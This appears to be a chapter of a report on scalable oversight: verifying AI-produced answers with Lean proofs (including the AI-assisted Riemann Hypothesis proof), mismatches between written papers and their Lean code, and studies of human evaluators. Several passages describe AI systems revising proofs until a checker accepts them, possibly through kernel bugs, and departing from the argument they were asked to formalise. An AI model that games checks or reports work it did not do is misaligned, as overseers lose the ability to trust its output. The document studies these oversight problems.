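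The claim therefore changes almost nothing for an evaluator. She still checks a proposed setting by going down the list of rules. Finding a working setting with the algorithm would still take more steps than any fixed power of n allows, so the question of P and NP stays open. The small change is for "no" answers. If the algorithm counts zero working settings, a full record of the run is a certificate that none exists. For large enough puzzles, that record would be shorter than an exponential one, but still much too long to use.

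Researchers who built on the hypothesis have more to revise. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays a report in WIRED, one of them, Daniel Lokshtanov, expected about 50 of his papers to become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues show, however, that many of the results survive under a weaker assumption from 1990, which rules out an exponent such as n^0.99 but allows the one above. Impagliazzo told AFP, in *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, that the result does not threaten computer security, though later work based on it might require stronger encryption.

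Experts have not formally accepted the claim, but many already work as if it were true. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, are helping to organise an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they have written that nobody should take their participation as certification. Dias and Lima describe the review as still under way and treat the proof as correct without assessing it. Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, is more cautious, writing "if the reported bounds hold", and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

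The careful wording is right for now, although the evidence for the claim is strong. Two companies' models reached the result separately, and both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. A formal proof is a certificate that a computer can check. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the time bound in OpenAI's Lean proof is slightly weaker than the one in its paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Reviewers still have to judge whether the formal statement describes running time correctly, which depends on how it models a computer.

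Timing the program can't make up for a gap in that review. Running it on small puzzles could show that it counts correctly, but the promised speed would appear only on puzzles too large to exist. The claim is about what happens as n grows without limit, so people have to rely on the proof.

### What makes an answer hard to check

Most requests to a question-answering system are nothing like a 3-SAT puzzle, and their answers can be hard to check for different reasons. Cleo Nardo counts nine kinds of hard-to-verify task in the title of an April 2026 post listed on LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page. The five obstacles below are broader, and several can apply to the same task.

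Claims that something doesn't exist are hard to confirm outside mathematics too. A system may report that a program has no security hole, or that nobody has published a certain result. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but failing to find one may only mean that the evaluator didn't look in the right place.

The word "best" often implies that no better answer exists. Suppose a water company asks for the shortest network of pipes that connects twelve villages. The evaluator can add up the lengths in the system's plan and confirm that it reaches every village, but to confirm that it is the shortest, she has to rule out every shorter plan. If the company asks instead for a network under 40 kilometres, the first two checks are enough. The company is then less certain about cost, but it can check the answer in an afternoon.

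If one of an object's thousand components is faulty, an evaluator who inspects a hundred at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling can show that most components are sound, but a single faulty one may cause a bridge or an encryption program to fail.

A theorem by Irit Dinur, which Brunner and colleagues use, makes spot checks more effective for exact problems. It turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a somewhat larger one that has a solution if the original does. Otherwise, every setting of the new puzzle's switches breaks at least a fixed fraction of its rules. A false solution that might have broken only one rule in the original must now break many, so a spot check is likely to catch it. If the fraction were one in a hundred, checking 500 rules at random would miss the false solution less than 1 per cent of the time. The system has to commit to its setting before it learns which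 rules the evaluator will check. The method works only when someone has already written the whole question as exact rules, which nobody has done for whether a bridge is safe.

Some answers come without a certificate because they rest on knowledge the evaluator lacks. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that this may be the usual case. They think an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't. They reason that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest NP problems quickly, so a system that seems to do so has probably learned something about which cases occur in nature. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

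If they are right, many valuable answers will be like an experienced doctor's hunch, which may be very reliable but which the doctor can't fully justify to someone without her experience. However, the 2026 results in mathematics point to another kind of advantage. There the systems found arguments that people had missed, and an argument can be written out for others to check. (Where neither a certificate nor a written argument is enough, an evaluator may learn more by questioning the system, or by having a second system challenge it.)

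Checking an answer can be slow even when the test is simple, as with the composite bridge support meant to last fifty years.

Waiting doesn't help when people dispute the standard. Two evaluators can agree on every consequence of a new bus timetable and still disagree about whether it is better, because one cares more about commuters and the other about villages with no other transport. The operator can choose a standard in advance and write it into the specification so that the evaluator can check the timetable against it, but people who wanted a different standard will still think the answer is wrong.

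### Is checking usually easier than doing?

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how often checking is easier than doing, as it is in the factoring example. Wentworth denies that it generally is, while Christiano thinks it usually is.

Computer programs provide a simple example in support of Wentworth's side. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since "print 1" will do, but checking whether a given program stops can be extremely hard. If a program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stops only if it finds one, the evaluator would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine whether every program stops.

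Sudoku, factoring and much of research support Christiano's view. ETH stood for 27 years before anyone announced a disproof. Within weeks, Dias and Lima had explained the main ideas of the sixty-page proof using little more than school algebra, and had extracted constants that the proof did not state. Reading and explaining the proof took them far less time than the field had spent searching for one. But they did not certify it, and reading is not always so quick. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London that October complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that were almost impossible for people to understand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

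The number of acceptable answers explains part of the difference between these cases. When only one answer is right, as with the sorted list, checking can't be much harder than doing the task, because the evaluator could do it herself and compare. When many answers are acceptable, her own answer may not help her judge the one she received. An engineer who can design a safe column may still not know whether a strange branching support is safe. Countless programs eventually stop, so being able to write one doesn't help an evaluator judge whether another will.

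It also matters whether the evaluator has to judge every answer the system gives her. If she may refuse any program that comes without a proof that it stops, the system can choose a program for which this is easy to prove, and her job becomes simple again. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether operators can insist on checkable answers without losing the ones they most need. They lose little with software, where a plainer program often does the same job, but they may lose a lot with a new drug or an economic policy, where an equally good answer with a short certificate may not exist.

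Insisting on a certificate also works only if the operator knows what it should certify, and the engineer who forgot about scour did not. Someone who thinks most serious failures are of this kind will side with Wentworth, even while accepting everything complexity theorists have shown about NP.

People can measure whether a particular AI system recognises right answers to a particular kind of question more easily than it produces them, but they have to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose a language model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Testers then show it a right and a wrong answer to each question, and it picks the right one 70 times. A model that could recognise only the 40 answers it can produce would also score about 70, because it would get those 40 pairs right and guess correctly on about half of the other 60. Only a score clearly above 70 would be evidence that the model can recognise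 right answers it can't find.

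## Proofs checked by computer

A proof can certify claims that no list of examples could confirm, including claims that something does not exist. It helps an evaluator only if she can check it, and in 2026 AI systems produced proofs that ran to millions of lines. With a proof assistant, a computer does nearly all the checking, and the evaluator has to judge only which statement has been proved.

### A small theorem in Lean

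Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft in 2013 so that programmers could prove their code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians later began using it to check arguments they were unsure of. Peter Scholze, for instance, wanted to convince himself that one of his difficult theorems was right.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

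```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines, up to `:=`, are the statement that if two natural numbers a and b are each twice some number, then so is a + b. The rest is the proof. It uses m for half of a, n for half of b, and m + n for half of the sum. `omega`, a helper program for simple arithmetic, then proves the remaining equation, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

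Nobody has to trust `omega`, because it writes out a detailed proof of the equation and the kernel checks every step. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same as checking that a piece of code returns the type of data it declares. In *Lean*, their notes for an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and they consider this design a natural fit for AI. As with `omega`, a language model's mistakes in writing Lean lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

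Mathlib starts from three axioms beyond Lean's basic logic. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets an author pick an object once she knows that one exists, and the third lets her treat related objects as equal when she builds a new collection from them. An author can also add her own axioms, including the statement she was supposed to prove. She can write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will provisionally accept whatever she builds on it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command lists the axioms behind any theorem. It also warns about shortcuts that hand part of the check to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

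Suppose the kernel accepts the theorem above and the list shows nothing beyond the standard axioms. Then the sum of any two even natural numbers is even, provided that the kernel has no relevant bug and the axioms do not contradict one another. The kernel pays no attention to the theorem's name. It would also accept this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) : ∃ k, a + b = k :=
  ⟨a + b, rfl⟩
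```

This version has the same name but claims only that the sum of two numbers is some number. A person has to read the statement to notice the difference. An output's audit surface is the part that a person must still read and judge after machines have checked the rest. In the example, it is three of the six lines. A theorem with a million-line proof may have an audit surface that is hardly longer, because the evaluator needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

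### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If so, a known formula always gives a close estimate of the number of primes below any given number.

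Alpöge published a four-page note and, instead of a paper, a Lean library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. He had begun serious work on 6 October and reached the proof in mid-November. By then, he wrote, Claude had "far outpaced" him. He admitted limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Alpöge therefore could not vouch for the proof from his own understanding of it, and no one else had time to read it.

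A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They applied four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. The post is dated eight days before the release, so nobody had adjusted the standard to suit this proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, each of which rules out a different failure.

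Dozens of people compiled the library on their own computers without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. The release therefore has no missing pieces and does not depend on a machine that its author set up specially.

Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). If Alpöge or Claude had assumed the hypothesis anywhere in the 17 million lines, or left a `sorry` in them, the list of axioms would have included it.

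Lean files can contain programs that run while the library compiles, and a malicious program could in principle interfere with the checking. The communities therefore exported the proof to a file that contains the proof steps but no executable code, and gave that file to the other checkers.

Other people wrote those checkers, several in different programming languages. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in a little over three. A third, lean4lean, also accepted every module, although five needed a second run with a higher limit on computing steps. If the official kernel has a bug that lets false proofs through, these programs are unlikely to share it. They could still share a flaw in Lean's logic, since they all implement it. To rule that out too, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept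 a false proof as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the exported file, but Sutherland's log still showed that run in progress on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. Someone else may have finished the check first. This discrepancy matters little, because the kernel had already replayed the modules in Sutherland's tests and the other checkers had accepted the complete file.

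None of these checks would reveal whether the library had proved something else and called it the Riemann Hypothesis. Members of the Lean community mention a changed theorem statement, along with extra axioms, as a typical fault in claimed proofs. In this case, the theorem could be compared with an existing statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign one, so the statement excludes that point.) Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed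 that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

That leaves the chance that Mathlib's own statement is wrong. Experts in Lean and in number theory had read it carefully. Sutherland also checked whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics. Such a test is most informative when the equivalent statement is about different objects. Guy Robin proved in 1984, for example, that the hypothesis is equivalent to this:

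For every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln ln n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

This doesn't mention the zeta function. If Mathlib's definition of that function had been slightly wrong, an attempt to derive a statement like Robin's would probably have failed.

Together, the checks are very strong evidence, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the result as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The checks cover the original hypothesis and its extension to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures that are sometimes also called "generalised". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It still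 listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. By that date, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of the methods for his colleagues.

### Bugs in the checkers

Lean's kernel is a program that people wrote, and Lean has had bugs, so the claim on its home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is too strong. Sozeau and colleagues, who built a verified checker for the proof assistant Coq, reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel.

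Bugs of this kind usually need contrived code to trigger them, so they seldom affect proofs that human mathematicians write in good faith. An AI system that keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts something may trigger one by accident. This makes independent checkers more valuable for AI-written proofs than they were for human ones. They also need little computing time. Once Alpöge's proof was in the exported file, a second check took less than half an hour.

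### A checked theorem beside a different written proof

People who want to understand a result need an argument they can read, so AI companies often publish an ordinary paper along with the Lean code. OpenAI did this for its result that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid subject to a suitable outside force can start smoothly and still reach infinite speeds in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the paper with the code and found that they prove different intermediate results.

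They begin with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the proof that the model was supposed to translate is still wrong.

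In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, one step has to undo an operation N, which takes the rate of change of a function F along a fixed slanting direction. F depends on two coordinates and repeats in both. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the Lean code then give these bounds:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

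Here m is any whole number from 0 up, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean bound uses m + 5. The Lean bound is weaker, so it does not confirm the paper's.

The paper's argument for four extra derivatives is short enough to check. Any such F is a sum of waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives multiplies that by |k|ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by at most about |k|, which leaves at most about 1/|k|³. Roughly r waves have frequencies near r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof assumes one more bounded derivative to get 1/|k|⁴, which makes the sum easier to handle. This mismatch is no reason to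 think that the paper's estimate is false.

The other main example is harder to dismiss as a matter of convenience. To show that two solutions with certain properties are the same, the paper and the Lean proof both bound a term involving pressure, but they use different bounds, and neither can simply replace the other. The paper bounds the term by a measure of how large the difference between the solutions is. The bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and it comes from a different argument.

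Bastounis and colleagues explain how such mismatches arise. The AI system is given a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof to guide it. It writes Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks that the code follows the written proof, and if that proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Because of the mismatches, a reader can't treat the Lean code as proof that every lemma in the written paper is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They don't cast doubt on the theorem as stated in Lean, because the kernel checked the Lean proof itself. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. OpenAI's repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the "results" in its papers, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems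 but misleading if a reader takes it to include every lemma.

The mismatch doesn't matter to an operator who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it does to one who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper. She might prefer a paper written from the Lean proof, since that is the argument known to be right, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation would need checking too. The Lean code is also awkward to write a paper from. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and found many unnecessary intermediate claims. Removing the intermediate claims and arguing directly shortens 40 per cent of the proofs, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib.

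Comparing a paper with its code may be easier than the critics suggest. They call their manual checks highly time-consuming, yet GPT-6 Astra pointed out the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes. Their question to the model already expressed a suspicion about that lemma, so its agreement alone is weak evidence. But it named the lines involved, so the critics could check them directly.

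### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much larger claim that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument begins with a textbook author who picks one equation from an infinite list of polynomial equations. She defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

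The algebra is trivial if r exists, but there may be no such n. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, for example, has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no n fits the definition and the textbook's sentence doesn't refer to anything. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts it. A faithful translator, they argue, would have to refuse. To do that reliably, it would have to decide, for every equation on the list, whether a suitable n exists. No program can do this, even with an imaginary machine that could tell whether any given program stops. More elaborate examples are harder still, with no limit to the difficulty.

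The mathematics rests on well-established results, but it doesn't fully support the slogan, because it shows only that no translator can handle every possible text correctly. Similarly, Turing proved that no general method can decide whether any given program stops, yet programmers still prove that particular programs do. The argument also requires the translator to do more than translate. A person who couldn't tell whether n exists would write "if there is such an n, then …", or would list its existence as a separate claim that the author still has to prove. Neither requires an impossible calculation. The default value of 0 is a real trap, but a reviewer can learn to look for it.

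In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, using mostly other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean experts soon objected. Meta had reported success with 56 per cent of the statements in one book, but a reviewer who looked for an accurate statement couldn't find any. Another reviewer found that the parts of a geometry book that the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are comments on individual books, not an audit of all 26, but they show that AI checkers can approve translations that a specialist rejects at a glance.

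### Ten results and 218 definitions

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, so volunteers only had to confirm a match. Most research results have no such statement in Mathlib. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, mostly on problems that had been open for decades, and OpenAI had to supply the formal statements as well as the proofs.

Kallel, a strategy consultant, and El Louadi, who works at a management school in Tunis, measured that release but take no position on the mathematics. The proofs come to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the size of the statements, which come to 55.6 kilobytes. OpenAI had put the statements in twelve small, separate files so an auditor could find them easily. The proofs had no gaps, used only the standard axioms and came set up for independent checking.

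But the statements contain 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote for the purpose, supporting 38 theorems. A result on arranging points on spheres has 60 of the definitions, while two other results have three each. An auditor must compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term, so a short file can still take a specialist days. The release's records give its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi note that this doesn't rule out a person having read the statements. Their count doesn't separate definitions that duplicate Mathlib's from definitions of things Mathlib lacked, and only the duplicates were avoidable.

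They conclude from these figures that, in general, a mathematician who reads a proof line by line also finds out whether the statement makes sense. When a machine checks the proof instead, someone has to check the statement separately, which is a rather thankless job. They contrast the August release with OpenAI's result of May 2026, a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at equal distances. Five mathematicians published a version of that argument for human readers on the day the result was announced, and other mathematicians soon accepted it.

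Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that two cases from one company are a small basis for a general law. The Riemann Hypothesis is a partial counterexample, since dozens of people came forward within a day to check it. But it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and most of the checkers only had to run software because its statement was ready.

### The Connes dispute

One of the ten results led to a public argument. The mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from their von Neumann algebras, which are much larger objects built from the groups. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample, an infinite family of different groups that all have the same algebra.

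Within a day, a critic wrote that the groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions, which requires certain sets inside each group to be infinite. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its reasoning. The critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the critique looked machine-written. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no record that any qualified specialist had read the 223-line formal statement, with its 22 local definitions, and reported what it means.

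The position had improved by 10 September, when *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. Only one assessment deals with the Connes result, and it is favourable. Meanwhile, a mathematician named Zhou, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had constructed a pair of different groups that share an algebra. If Zhou's argument is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's argument is wrong. Nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family.

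The audit provides only modest evidence. The audit's authors took part in the review project that produced the assessments, several of the assessments check only parts of an argument, and one specialist wanted major revisions before calling another of the ten proofs fully checked. Still, there are now two separate reasons to think the Connes conjecture is probably false, and little remains to support the original critique.

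The audit also records an early case in which reviewers wrongly reported a fatal mistake in a result about quantum games. The manuscript marked the probability of losing a game with a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The reviewers were therefore refuting a formula that isn't in the manuscript, about the probability of winning. They withdrew the objection when they saw the typeset page.

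Another of the ten results gained support without anyone rereading its proof. It states that a problem used in cryptography is hard to approximate to within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. A later paper by Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers define the problem in the same way, Song's theorem implies the earlier one.

### From theorems to programs

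The same tools work for software, Lean's original purpose. In *Lean*, a lecture in Minnesota, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), described how a general-purpose AI model had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. A natural specification for compression is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification, so someone who cares about file size has to specify that separately.

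That proof is about the Lean version of zlib, not the original, which is written in another language. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, start from the code that people run. Their tools convert cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean, other researchers' libraries supply the mathematical specification, and AI systems write the proofs. They observe that the AI systems cannot compromise soundness, because the kernel checks every proof. An operator still has to trust the specification and the conversion tool. If the tool gets an instruction wrong, the proof will be about a slightly different program.

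She also has to know how much of the program the proofs cover. In October 2025 the company Succinct announced, in *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube*, a project to verify all the core processor components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The following May, after a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* what the proofs had established. They had shown strong security properties for certain parts of the system, so a reader would have been wrong to take "formally verified" as describing all of it.

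### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to require proofs of safety from powerful AI systems before people rely on them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe what this would take. The operator needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee of perfect safety.

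For the bridge support, the world model would describe the concrete, the traffic and the river, and the specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance of collapse per year. A proof that the design meets this limit would be useful, but if the model of the river leaves out scour, the bridge could still fall even though the proof is correct.

Critics consider this the central weakness. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof guarantees something about symbols, not about the world. He adds that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model in the necessary detail, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body.

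Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, because it can be deliberately pessimistic and include uncertainty about anything nobody has measured. Engineers do this when they assume weaker concrete and heavier lorries than they expect. The reply is convincing where people know roughly what can go wrong. Bridge engineers know about scour, the erosion of the riverbed around foundations, because it has brought down bridges, and they set their margins using that record. Nobody has a comparable record for a system more capable than its designers, so nobody knows how pessimistic its model should be.

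The objection is weaker when the property concerns a program rather than its effects. For instance, whether a program can read a file it has no permission to open depends mostly on code and on a processor whose makers have specified its behaviour in detail. An operator who receives software from a question-answering system can reasonably ask now for a proof of such a property. If she receives a drug or an economic policy, she can still ask for proofs about the calculations behind it, but those proofs don't cover whether patients recover or prices fall.

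## How well people judge answers they could not have produced

An evaluator who receives a new drug or an economic policy usually has no formal proof of the part that matters to her. If she also lacks the knowledge to work out the answer herself, she has to judge it by indirect signs, such as how well it is written, whether the few steps and claims she can check are correct, and how often the system has been right before. These signs can help her, but they can also mislead her.

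### What evaluators go by

Good writing used to be some evidence of good mathematics. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

An example with invented numbers shows how a reader can lose writing quality as a clue to whether a proof is right. Suppose half the proofs she receives are wrong, and people write 90 per cent of the right ones well but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A well-written proof then has an 82 per cent chance of being right. If a machine writes 90 per cent of both kinds well, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as before she read it.

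Checking a few steps works best when the checker picks them at random, but people tend to pick the steps they understand, and the mistake may be in one they don't. The mistake can also be tiny. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, and a day later it withdrew three of them. According to The Indian Express, a sign error in one manuscript had invalidated a construction that the other two used.

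Looking things up has a similar weakness, because the claims that are easiest to look up are often background facts that a wrong answer shares with the right one. For example, a legal answer may quote a real rule accurately but misapply it, so someone who looks up the rule will confirm the quotation and may miss the error.

A system's past record is an average that may not apply to the question at hand. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. It answered 98.3 per cent correctly in a set of short factual questions and 19.3 per cent in a set of very hard academic ones. Its accuracy was 68.9 per cent across the eight harder sets, but only 37.7 per cent on the questions where it was least confident. An evaluator who relied on the overall record would greatly overestimate the system's accuracy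 on those questions.

### The score to beat

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person answered four questions, each with two possible answers. They chose correctly 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model.

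GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so people would have done better by accepting its first answer every time. Some studies would still report their result as a success because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, they compare a person working with the AI to a person working alone. To find out what a person's checking adds, studies should compare the result with accepting every answer, since that is what the operator would get without an evaluator.

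For questions with two possible answers, the condition for beating this baseline is simple. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that the evaluator overturns, and r the share of its right answers that she overturns by mistake. She ends up right on

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

of the questions. This is more than a only if c/r is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 75 per cent of the time, she must overturn wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she overturns right ones. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she must do so at more than nineteen times the rate. An evaluator whose judgement is good enough to improve on one system may therefore make a better system's answers worse.

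According to the extended version of the study, Recchia and colleagues gave each person one question on which the model's first answer was wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (37.5 per cent). Their overall score implies that they got about 18 per cent of the other questions wrong, although the model had been right. The first rate is only about twice the second, so people did not distinguish the model's wrong answers from its right ones well enough.

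Their doubts were still better than chance. They departed from the model's first answer on about 23 per cent of all questions, so doing this at random would have corrected only 23 per cent of its errors instead of 37.5. In 20 of the 72 cases the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation, but in another 40, people drew contradictions out of it, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. An operator might reasonably use such doubts to decide which answers to check again, but shouldn't rely on them alone to decide whether an answer is right.

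Accuracy also gives equal weight to rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one, but operators often don't consider these mistakes equally serious. If the bridge office rejects a sound design, it loses a few weeks, but if it accepts a bad one, people may die. An evaluator who catches a third of the bad designs could be worth having even if she rejects many good ones.

In an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. They suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy beats accepting every answer only while people know things that the system doesn't. People may also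 have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

### Twenty minutes of research

GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an early test of whether a search engine can make up for a lack of training in a field. In 2023, specialists did much better on the questions than skilled people from other fields who could use the web freely.

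Xu and colleagues gave people recruited online part of GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had not. Individuals scored 38.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2. Individuals would have gained about 30 points by accepting the model's answers. Because the questions were selected to be ones that outsiders fail, the gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions in the same fields. The participants also answered the questions from scratch rather than checking an answer.

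The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closer to an evaluator's job. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and revised their estimates again. Half the participants also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

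GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants who had its research questions scored 73 per cent and those without them scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each person had done about sixteen hours of research, but neither group scored higher than it would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many took finding nothing against an answer as a reason to believe it. One person wrote about a wrong answer, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

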